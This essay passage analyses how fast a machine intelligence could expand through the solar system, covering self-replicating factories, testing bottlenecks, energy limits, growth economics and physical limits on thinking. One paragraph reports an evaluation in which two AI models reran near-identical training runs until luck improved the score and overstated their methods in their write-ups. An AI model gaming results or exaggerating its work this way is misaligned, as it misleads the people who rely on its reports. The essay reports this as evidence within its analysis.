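Delays can also overlap. An intelligence could work on a hundred missing technologies at once, and would wait only as long as the longest chain of dependent steps took. If each step took 20 years, Bradbury's thousand years would require a chain of about 50 steps. Sandberg adds, in *What kinds of grand futures are there?*, that the machines need to solve the hardest problem only once. He compares replicators to computer processors, which are very hard to design but which automated factories then make by the billion.

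### How long a replicator takes to copy itself

The replicator is the most important missing technology, because its copying time limits how fast everything else can grow. Sandberg's estimates for a thin swarm range from 32 hours with bacterium-sized machines to 378 years with 100-tonne ones, based on his version of Merkle and Freitas's fourth-root rule.

Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* plots the mass and copying time of 126 biological species and nine artificial systems, some of them only proposals. The trendline through these points is a little slower than Sandberg's:

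copying time = 1.78 × 10^7 seconds × (mass in kilograms)^(1/4)

Most of the data come from living things. The next table compares the book's figures for some artificial systems with the times the trendline would give for the same masses.

| System | Mass | Copying time in the book | Copying time on the trendline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxons, small desert robots that Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed | about 20 kg | 4.6 months | 14 months |
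| 3D printers | 200 to 500 kg | 1 to 3 months, in effect | 25 to 32 months |
| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 1 year | 10 years |
| Freitas's space probe | 443 tonnes | 54 years | 15 years |

Freitas and Merkle consider the proposed designs close to the trendline. That is fair on a chart that spans nearly 20 orders of magnitude in mass, but a tenfold difference in replication time matters a great deal to a builder. Growing from one 100-tonne factory to Sandberg's thin swarm takes 51 doublings, which is 51 years at NASA's target of one year per copy and more than 500 years at the trendline's speed.

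The book's figure for the space probe is 54 years per copy, about a tenth of the 500 years that Armstrong and Sandberg attribute to Freitas. Even this very slow design would be too fast to explain Bradbury's thousand years, which would need a delay of about 170 years in every generation.

Mass is also a poor guide to how fast a whole industry grows. Everything humans have made weighs roughly a trillion tonnes, and the trendline implies that a machine of that mass would take over 3,000 years to copy itself, whereas the world economy doubles in about 23 years. An economy can use its new parts before it has finished a complete copy of itself. A new steel mill, for example, can supply its neighbours as soon as it opens. The rule therefore applies best to a single machine or a tightly connected factory. Copying time also depends on other features of the design, including the number of parts and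 how much of the control happens outside the machine. The book mentions a LEGO robot that copies itself unusually quickly for its mass because it starts from ready-made parts.

### Why the fastest times are out of reach

Bacterium-sized replicators would double about every half hour, and the last doubling would convert rock into half of the swarm's final mass. Melting that much rock in half an hour would take about 1.6 × 10^23 watts, nearly a million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If the machines did this on Earth and all the energy became heat, the planet's surface would reach about 8,600 K, hotter than the surface of the Sun.

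Very thin collectors could gather that much power if they were already spread out around the Sun. But spreading them out takes months. Machines that could double every half hour would soon have to wait for sunlight and raw material, so transport would limit their growth before their copying speed did.

The machines would then gain little from copying themselves so quickly. A year of transport in every generation limits a swarm to about 58-fold growth a year, and replicators that doubled every two months could keep up with that. Adding two months of manufacturing to each generation would lengthen the project from about 12 years to about 14. By the trendline, a replicator that copies itself in two months would weigh about eight grams, but judging by 3D printers, a much heavier machine might also copy itself that fast. An intelligence could therefore expand almost as fast as is practical without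 building replicators as small as bacteria.

### Molecular machines or large factories

Bradbury still expected molecular machines to prove better. His 11-day schedule for Mercury depended on them, as he told Leitl in July 1999. When Bradbury asked Freitas why molecular factories would be better than the large ones in the NASA study, Freitas answered, "The parts count is lower". A conventional factory must make thousands of different screws, bearings, motors and circuits. A machine that builds with atoms needs only the 10 to 15 kinds of atom that Bradbury mentioned, and all atoms of the same kind work equally well. The machine therefore needs far fewer kinds of part to copy itself, which should make closure easier.

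Small machines are also fast, because their arms can move at about the same speed as large arms but have much less distance to cover. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* predicts that the copying time of any one mechanical design will grow in proportion to its length, and so to the cube root of its mass. Under this rule, a thousandfold increase in mass would make copying take ten times as long, compared with 5.6 times under the fourth-root rule for living things.

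*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also reports an analysis by the nanotechnology writer J. Storrs Hall of factories in which tiny machines make parts for larger machines, which make parts for still larger ones. Adding another stage of twice the size multiplies the factory's mass by eight but its output by only four, so the factory takes twice as long to produce its own mass. To avoid this slowdown, Hall suggested a branching layout in which the channels change in length and width by different amounts, as blood vessels do. He cautioned that nobody knew whether real assembly machinery could use such a layout.

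Freitas and Merkle also argue that a large factory might need 2 to 20 years to multiply a millionfold, by which time its design could be obsolete. They say molecular replicators with a copying time of 1,000 seconds could do it in about two and a half days. Twenty doublings at that speed would take under six hours, so the advantage is larger than they claim. But the obsolescence argument is aimed at human investors, who want their money back within a few years. An intelligence that planned for centuries could accept a slow start and upgrade its factories as they grew.

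The main case for large factories is that people already know how to make the parts. Furnaces, motors and machine tools exist, while a general-purpose molecular assembler remains a proposal. The speed of molecular machines is also uncertain. According to the book, the assembler it proposes would have to copy itself at least a thousand times faster to match living things of its size.

Large factories can also gain speed by dividing up the work. Adding identical arms to a replicator doesn't help much, because it then has more arms to copy, but Hall argues that specialisation can. He compares a simple replicator, made of an arm and a receiver for broadcast instructions, with a complex one that has about 100 assembly lines for gears, shafts, pipes and other parts. The complex design is harder to invent, but each line can make its one product quickly.

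In September 1999 Bradbury claimed that a Dyson shell of microprocessors was possible within 300 years without nanotechnology, if silicon production kept growing at its then-current rate. A list member replied that the same kind of extrapolation from the nineteenth century would give a Dyson shell made of horse dung. Bradbury (1999), in *Self-replicating factories*, answered that the essential requirement was a factory that could make more factories, whatever the size of its parts. He proposed standard blocks between a micrometre and a millimetre across, each with a simple processor, internal plumbing and hooks to attach it to its neighbours. He thought existing methods for making microscopic machinery could produce them.

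According to the trendline, a self-copying machine of this kind that weighed a milligram would copy itself in about a week. Starting with one, the machines would reach the mass of the thin swarm in about 20 months, given enough energy and material. Bradbury's proposal therefore offers most of the useful speed while avoiding the least certain technology. He left the hard part, making blocks that can build more blocks from raw material, to "clever design".

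### Whether thinking can replace testing

How long such design work would take depends on how much a fast mind can work out without experiments. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that once models can automate AI research, the automated engineers can solve the remaining bottlenecks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) quote this claim to motivate their analysis in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*

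A result in mathematics strongly supports this. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid motion can produce infinite speeds in a finite time, settling a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If all the agents worked throughout, they did about a century of agent time in less than four days. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI started after hearing rumours that two researchers had solved a related problem, which may have helped by suggesting that a solution was within reach.

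Medicine shows how much slower physical testing can be. Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and to choose the protein it acts on (*Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026). The final stage of testing is due to enrol 320 patients and follow their treatment for 52 weeks. The trial's leading investigator, quoted by Insilico Medicine (2026), expects approval three to four years after this stage begins, if all goes well.

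The treatment itself takes only one of those years. Most of the rest is spent recruiting patients, analysing the results and getting regulators' approval, which a more capable organisation might speed up. Some of the 52 weeks of treatment might also be avoidable, since an earlier trial found signs of better lung function after 12 weeks. But treating 52 patients for a week each would not show what a drug does to people over a year, and more thinking in parallel would not shorten this or any other process that has to run in sequence.

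Machines that build other machines do not need patients or a drug regulator, so their tests could be much shorter. To test a replicator properly, engineers have to let it make at least one copy, and preferably let the copy make another, because small faults can accumulate over generations. The time for testing is roughly:

testing time = number of successive rounds × length of one round

An intelligence can try many variants in each round and use better theory to reduce the number of rounds, but the length of a round depends on how long the machine takes to copy itself. Ten rounds of one copy each would take ten years for a factory that copies itself in a year, 20 months for a machine that needs two months, and less than three hours for one that needs 1,000 seconds. The best argument for small replicators may be that they would be quicker to perfect, even where transport later cancelled their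 speed advantage. Faster copying also makes them more dangerous. Freitas and Merkle warn that microscopic replicators could produce offspring up to a million times faster than large ones, and so would be much more likely to evolve in unplanned ways if their designers allowed mutations.

AI research lies between proving theorems and testing drugs, because its experiments run entirely on computers but still take time and money. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models tried to invent a new way of training AI systems. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, a method in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

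GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers adjusted for its slower training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and in their write-ups they exaggerated how new and effective their methods were. Two newer models had probably learned about the human method during training, but they did not match it either. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, as well as having them, remains a bottleneck.

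*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* similarly reports that agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research projects without human help, but had made no substantial progress on the main questions after six days.

These results come from models available in 2026, and Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast, so they are weak evidence of how a far more capable system would perform. But the contrast with the Navier–Stokes proof probably reflects a lasting difference between the two kinds of work. A proof checker rejects a wrong step immediately, so thousands of agents can make mistakes without losing much time. In a noisy experiment, a useless method can look successful by luck, and finding out takes more experiments. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that even if agents overcome their present weaknesses, the need for computing power and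 data from real-world experiments may slow them down.

Thinking can replace testing where theory is exact and a computer can check the answer. Orbits, mirrors and the strength of known materials come fairly close to this, but wear, contamination and the behaviour of millions of interacting machines would still need testing. For machines that copy themselves quickly, testing might take months or years. It would take centuries only if the design needed many successive rounds of testing and each round lasted decades.

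### Technologies that need a great deal of power

Leitl suggested that one high-threshold technology might be making microscopic black holes, which could turn matter into energy. A black hole of a million tonnes contains 9 × 10^25 joules, by Einstein's E = mc². Making one out of concentrated light would take at least that much energy, which is about what humanity would use in 140,000 years at its present rate and what the Sun emits in a quarter of a second. The builders would also have to squeeze the light into a space far smaller than a proton, which nobody knows how to do.

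The wait would depend on whether the machines could keep growing in the meantime. If they stayed on Earth and within Freitas's ceiling of 10^15 watts, collecting the energy would take nearly 3,000 years. If they went into space and doubled their power every year, after 20 years they would have enough power to collect it in seven weeks.

Leitl's most extreme examples, technologies that need the whole output of the Sun, could not slow the capture of that output, because the machines would have to capture it without them. Such technologies could still matter for what the machines do next, such as travelling to other stars. Lower thresholds could delay expansion within the solar system if growth stalled below the power needed to cross them. A colony on Triton might stall in this way if it needed a large fusion reactor and had only the faint local sunlight to power its construction. Importing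 power or a finished reactor would get the colony past the threshold, so such thresholds are a greater risk to an isolated colony than to a connected industry.

### The economic case for bottlenecks

Some economists doubt rapid growth for a more general reason, which is that improving one technology does little for an economy that depends on many others. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, gives the example of electricity. Much of what consumers pay for it covers delivery, so even if generating it cost nothing, the immediate effect on the economy would be small. He concludes that a technology could cause very rapid growth only if it improved almost every kind of capital, meaning anything that helps to make what people want.

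Hanson's model also includes people's willingness to invest. Let s be the share of capital that goes into making more capital, and i the share of an investment's return that the investor keeps. Let p be the yearly rate at which people discount the future, and n the growth rate of the population. With the ordinary degree of caution that he assumes, the return A that capital must produce each year is:

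A = (p − n) ÷ (i − s)

Hanson's figures for 1995 were p = 3%, n = 1.4%, i = 50% and s = 34%, which imply a return of 10%. For people to raise s to 49%, the return would have to be 160%. People who expect to be much richer next year see little reason to save today unless saving pays extremely well. Very fast growth therefore requires very high returns even on the worst project anyone funds. Judging by the slow rise in saving since 1750, he thought the accumulation of new technologies might bring this about in roughly a century and a half.

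Much of this argument depends on human investors. A single machine intelligence that owned its factories could reinvest everything without paying investors to wait for returns. Hanson's breadth requirement still applies, but an AI that could do any human job would come close to meeting it, because nearly all production uses labour. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that labour limits growth because an economy can build more machines but not more people. Once machines can do the labour too, all the main inputs can grow together, though the paper adds that new bottlenecks might appear soon afterwards.

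Hanson later predicted, based on earlier jumps in the growth rate, an economy that doubles every 7 to 16 days (quoted in Vinding 2017, *The future of growth*). At that pace, 44 doublings would take between ten months and two years.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding expects bottlenecks to matter much more. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, he points out that people already use their best tools to build better ones. His example, taken from the software engineer Ramez Naam, is Intel, which designs its chips on computers that contain its earlier chips, yet its growth slowed as it became larger. Vinding argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly started writing software, they would soon run short of hardware and energy, and would have to expand the entire economy to keep going.

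This seems right, but the entire economy need not grow slowly. In Binder's model, steel and machine tools limit growth even when energy is free, yet the economy can double in four to eight months. Intel is a weaker example because it depends on human suppliers and on customers who want more chips. A machine industry that used its own products would not have to find buyers.

Vinding also notes that the world economy's growth rate has fallen from about 6% a year in 1965 to about 3%, even though the economy doubled three times in that period. He thinks a decline over so many doublings may be unprecedented, and that the fastest growth may already be over. The decline is a reason to be cautious about forecasts that extend a rising curve. It is less informative about an industry without human workers, because population growth slowed over the same decades and machines could not yet make up for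 the missing workers.

The most pessimistic forecasts rest on similar reasoning. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) discusses work by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which AI raises output by only 4% by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. They treat production as a chain with weak links, so the tasks machines do badly limit the gains from the tasks they do well. The forecast could be right about the next few decades on Earth without applying to an expansion through the solar system. Machines with these weak links could not run an industry in space by themselves, and once machines could do so, the main reason for the slow forecast would be gone.

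In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu consider explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but they think high confidence is unwarranted, partly because it is still unclear whether physical bottlenecks would limit production. They are less worried about the ultimate limits of physics. According to Discover Magazine, they replied that sunlight supplies the Earth with around 10^16 watts, while humanity uses about 10^13. But an economy whose energy use doubled every year would need all of that sunlight in little more than a decade.

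## Whether a limit on expansion is also a limit on intelligence

In May 2002, Bradbury concluded from his projection of a thousand years of slow expansion that a hard takeoff, and even "the whole concept of a singularity", was questionable. His conclusion follows if a takeoff means gaining control of matter quickly, because even a very clever intelligence would have to wait for shipments and new factories.

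"Takeoff" can also mean a rapid gain in intelligence. Slow expansion would slow that gain only if becoming much more intelligent requires much more matter or energy.

### Whether superintelligence would need a star

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that it needs far more energy than any country has. In a preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, they wrote that the energy use of present-day computers "will prevent" a superintelligence. In the published version they call one highly unlikely in the foreseeable future with current computer designs, but not impossible in principle. They estimate the power it would need as:

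power = power of one brain × f × G × s

Here f is how much less efficient computers are than brains, G is the number of people the machine has to match, and s is the margin by which it has to beat them. The calculation uses 12 watts for a brain's power consumption. It sets s at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

Their value for f comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in fine biological detail. A supercomputer drawing 270 kilowatts took more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in ten million neurons. Scaled up to a human brain, the same slow simulation would draw 2.7 billion watts. Stiefel and Coggan compare this with 12 watts, multiply by 30,000 to correct for the slowness, and get 2.7 × 10^13. (Their inputs actually give about a quarter of that, which makes little difference to the argument.)

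A machine would then need 9.7 × 10^14 watts to outthink one person, and 7.8 × 10^24 watts, or 2% of the Sun's output, to outthink all eight billion people together. If the second figure were right, machines would have to complete about 38 of the 44 doublings before they could outthink humanity, and Bradbury's inference would be sound.

But f measures the energy needed to imitate neurons, which may have little to do with the energy needed to think. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator would also take vastly more energy than adding two numbers. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) had already raised this objection to the physicist Lawrence Krauss's claim that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need over ten trillion watts. Sandberg noted that a detailed model of a neuron takes about 1,200 arithmetic operations per millisecond, while a simpler one that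 may behave well enough takes 13. A person needs an hour to sort a thousand items that a computer can sort in microseconds. Sandberg concluded that the brain proves only that a system that efficient can exist, and that other designs might need far less energy.

Stiefel and Coggan reply that any design must do the same amount of computation. They accept that leaving out the biological detail might save a factor of 1,000, but say this would not solve the problem. However, it would nearly solve the smaller problem of powering a machine that only has to beat one person. With that saving, the machine would need 9.7 × 10^11 watts, slightly less than the US generating capacity of 1.2 × 10^12 watts that they use for comparison.

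Events since 2023 also count against the equation. With its value for f, the 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem would have needed about 3 × 10^18 watts if each did the work of one human brain. That is 160,000 times humanity's total power use, whereas all the world's data centres together averaged about 5.5 × 10^10 watts in 2025. Stiefel and Coggan would probably call mathematics a limited domain, as they do chess. But if machines already do some advanced intellectual work with far less power than the equation predicts, it can't give the minimum power for such work.

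Training is a better reason to worry about energy. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) contrasts the brain's 20 watts with the megawatts that training the largest models can take. A training run that drew ten megawatts for three months would use as much energy as about 4,000 brains use in 30 years. But a developer can copy a trained model, while every person has to learn separately.

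### How many minds an asteroid could power

Bradbury (2002) estimated how much thinking a single asteroid could support. He gave a "1 km" asteroid a volume of 4.2 × 10^9 cubic metres, which is correct if its radius is one kilometre, and assumed that a cubic centimetre of advanced computer could match 100,000 human brains. The whole asteroid would then match 4.2 × 10^20 brains, or about 50 billion for every person now alive. Bradbury added that collecting power and shedding heat would reduce this number, but did not work out by how much.

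Leitl answered that a cubic centimetre would not hold even one human equivalent, because the limit was how many bits a mind has to store and how complex its processing of them is. He estimated that a human equivalent would be the size of a small orange or a glass of water. The asteroid would hold about 2 × 10^13 of them at 200 cubic centimetres each, though he expected AI designed from scratch to be considerably denser.

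Both figures are based only on volume. If each of Bradbury's brain equivalents used 20 watts, a cubic centimetre of his computer would give off two million watts, twice the heat of the mechanical nanocomputers Drexler designed. Bradbury had quoted Drexler in *Reversible computing & MBrains* as saying that the heat from those nanocomputers "exceeds any possible means of cooling". A solid ball of Bradbury's computers the size of the asteroid would have a surface temperature of about 330,000 K.

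Machines could avoid the heat by spreading the asteroid out. At 2.5 tonnes per cubic metre, the rock weighs about 10^13 kilograms. If all of it became film weighing 100 grams per square metre, like Binder's solar panels, the film would cover 10^14 square metres, about four fifths of the area of the Earth's disc. If the film orbited at the Earth's distance from the Sun and turned 30% of the sunlight into electricity, it would supply 4.3 × 10^16 watts, some 2,000 times what humanity uses. It would radiate from both faces and settle at about 58°C, which ordinary computer chips can tolerate.

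This is enough power for 2 × 10^15 brains at 20 watts each. Energy therefore cuts Bradbury's figure by a factor of 200,000. That still leaves about 260,000 brains for every living person. If the film were ten times as heavy, there would be a tenth as many.

The answer also depends on how efficient the computers are. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a note from the research organisation Forethought, gives figures of about 10^13 operations per joule for present chips and about 3 × 10^19 for the limit of ordinary computing. The limit comes from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and from an estimate that each operation erases about ten bits. The table assumes that a brain does 10^15 operations a second, as Forethought does elsewhere.

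| Efficiency | Power per human equivalent | Human equivalents the asteroid could power |
|---|---|---|
| Chips of 2025 | 100 watts | 4 × 10^14 |
| The human brain | 20 watts | 2 × 10^15 |
| Forethought's limit for ordinary chips | 0.00003 watts | 1 × 10^21 |

Chips near that limit would have enough energy for even more minds than Bradbury claimed, so the supply of matter would become more important. If Leitl's orange-sized estimate is right, it is important already, because there would be room for only 20 trillion human equivalents. That is fewer than in any row of the table, but still about 2,600 for each living person.

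All of this could happen in well under a thousand years. Starting with one square kilometre of film, the machines would need 27 doublings to use up the asteroid. That would take about four and a half years if they doubled every two months, or 27 years if they doubled once a year, the rate NASA's study hoped for on the Moon.

They might not need the asteroid. Freitas's ceiling of 10^15 watts for industry on a habitable Earth would power 5 × 10^13 brains, or 6,000 for each living person. In *Brain limits*, Ralph Merkle expected a desktop computer built with mature nanotechnology to match between a billion and a trillion people. He estimated that it would perform 10^25 operations a second. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the computer would give off at least 29 kilowatts, so it would need serious cooling but not the resources of a second planet.

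### How far thinking could grow without expansion

A count of brains leaves out improvements in how well machines think. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill include these improvements by measuring effective compute, which treats halving the computing that software needs for a job as equivalent to doubling the number of chips. They estimate how much further four sources could raise effective compute.

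| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 13 | How efficiently people learn, and how far machines could improve on that |
| Better chips | about 6 | The distance from present chips to Landauer's limit |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | about 5 | 100 times AI's present share of electricity, and 3,000 times the present energy supply |
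| More chips, using the Sun's whole output | about 9 more | A billion times the energy that Earth could capture |

The first three rows add up to 24 orders of magnitude, and only the last requires expansion through the solar system.

The software figure is the largest and the least certain. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson and colleagues, starts from an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10^24 operations. It assumes that GPT-6, then unreleased, would take 10^29, which leaves five orders of magnitude to gain before machines learn as efficiently as people. Improving on the brain would add another 4 to 12, for a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13. The paper gives 13 in the summary and 12 in the main text.

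Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a wider range of 6 to 16 and lists where the gains over the brain might come from. A brain sees little data for its size, spends only part of its time learning anything relevant, and has to grow out of cells and communicate through speech. Multiplying the guesses for all these factors gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, which Forethought trimmed to between 4 and 10 in case it had counted some gains twice. The largest past gain it found was only two orders of magnitude in three years. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Davidson said he had asked various people to guess the gains and others to review the results, and agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the model's range. The software estimate therefore rests on people's guesses, and could be wrong by several orders of magnitude in either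 direction.

The chip figure has firmer physics behind it. Forethought expects only about two of the six orders of magnitude to come from present kinds of chip, and the rest would need new technology. An older essay, *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, puts chips only three orders of magnitude from Landauer's limit. The estimates probably differ because the essay's is based on the energy needed to switch a transistor, while Forethought's is based on a whole arithmetic operation, which involves many transistors. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle use less energy than the limit.

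The Earth figure holds only if Earth does not need to stay habitable. Capturing 3,000 times the present energy supply would far exceed Freitas's ceiling of 50 times present use. Staying under that ceiling would cut the five orders of magnitude to between three and four, so expansion would add correspondingly more. The arithmetic behind the Sun figure is the most reliable of the four, but it assumes a complete Dyson swarm that powers only computers.

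An intelligence that wanted to run as many minds as possible would gain enormously from expanding, but the gain in ability may be much smaller. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently produced a jump in ability as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that continued, better software would add about four more such jumps, better chips two, more chips on Earth about two, and using the Sun's whole output about three. An intelligence that never left the Earth could make roughly eight of these eleven jumps, although nobody knows whether the pattern would hold so far beyond the data.

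Better software also needs no new hardware, so it could arrive quickly. Forethought's model assumes that AI has replaced each human researcher with 30 equally able systems that think 30 times as fast, and that the stock of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of software quality then takes the previous doubling's time multiplied by:

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here r is how many times software doubles when the total research effort doubles, and p measures how much extra researchers help when they work in parallel. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. The median guesses are 1.2 for r, 0.3 for p and 11 days for the first doubling. With these values, the first seven doublings would take about ten weeks and have the same effect as having 130 times as many copies of the software. Progress would then slow, because r falls in the model as software approaches its limit.

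The model gives a 57% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and an 18% chance that at least ten years would. Its authors trust these results to one significant figure at most. The results depend on AI that can do the research, which the models Epoch AI tested in 2026 could not yet do well. If such AI existed, thinking power could grow greatly within months, before machines had sent a factory to the Moon.

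Energy on Earth would become a limit later. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) describes work by the astrophysicists Laughlin and Adams, who apply Landauer's principle to the growth of computing. They calculate that in roughly a century, at recent growth rates, computing would need all the power that reaches the Earth. From then on, or sooner if growth sped up, the pace of expansion would limit thinking.

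### Why a larger mind may think more slowly

Adding hardware does not always make a single mind faster. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures the problem with a ratio:

S = length ÷ (signal speed × time for one step)

S is roughly the number of steps one part of a machine completes in the time a signal takes to reach it from another part. A human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at about 100 metres a second, and its neurons take about a millisecond per step, so S is about 1.

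Sandberg then imagines a "Jupiter brain" called Zeus, a diamond sphere 9,000 kilometres in radius whose switches take a trillionth of a second. For Zeus, S is about 4 × 10^10. If a signal took that many neural steps to cross a human brain, the crossing would last over a year. In a Dyson swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, signals between distant parts take 660 seconds on average, and the equivalent crossing would last about 21,000 years.

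Sandberg estimates that a mind that had to act as a single unit at human speed could be at most about 30,000 kilometres across. By the same reasoning, the limit at a million times human speed would be 30 metres. A solar system full of computers would therefore work more like a civilisation than like a single brain.

Heat makes it hard to keep a mind small. If a solid ball of computers gives off P watts per cubic metre and can't get hotter than T, its largest radius is:

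r = 3σT⁴ ÷ P

With a temperature limit of 1,000 K, a ball that gave off as much heat per litre as a human brain could have a radius of only about 12 metres. Sandberg points out that coolant and external radiators would allow a larger one. But Bradbury argued in *M-Brains trump J-Brains* that a solid computer the size of Jupiter would waste most of its energy pumping coolant, and would melt if it tried to use all of a star's power. Packing the parts closer together shortens signal delays but makes them harder to cool.

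Sandberg thought a mind could work around much of the communication delay by dividing itself into levels, as the human brain does. Fast local circuits in the brain handle most perception and movement, and slower processes step in when needed. A very large mind could have many more levels, making quick decisions locally and sharing slow ones across the whole. This would suit work that divides into independent parts. A long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last would still run best on a small machine, and using the matter of more planets would do little to speed it up.

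### Why growth can't become infinite

Some writers have described a singularity as a curve that rises to infinity on a particular date. Sandberg ruled this out on the Extropians list in October 1997, using a result from the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. A sphere of radius R metres that contains M kilograms of matter can hold at most this much information:

2.6 × 10^43 × M × R bits

Every real machine has a finite mass and size, so its memory must be finite too.

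Bekenstein's bound is far too loose to slow an intelligence's improvement soon. It would allow Bradbury's asteroid to hold up to 3 × 10^59 bits. Drexler's design for molecular memory, which Sandberg's 1999 paper puts at about 5 × 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre, would store only about 2 × 10^37 bits in the same volume. An intelligence could increase that design's storage density by a factor of about 10^22 before reaching the bound.

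In the very long run, however, the bound ties intelligence to expansion. Once a machine had packed its matter as full of information as physics allows, it could gain memory only by adding matter or taking up more space. At a constant density, the bound grows with the fourth power of the radius, and the radius can't grow faster than light, so memory could not keep doubling at regular intervals forever.
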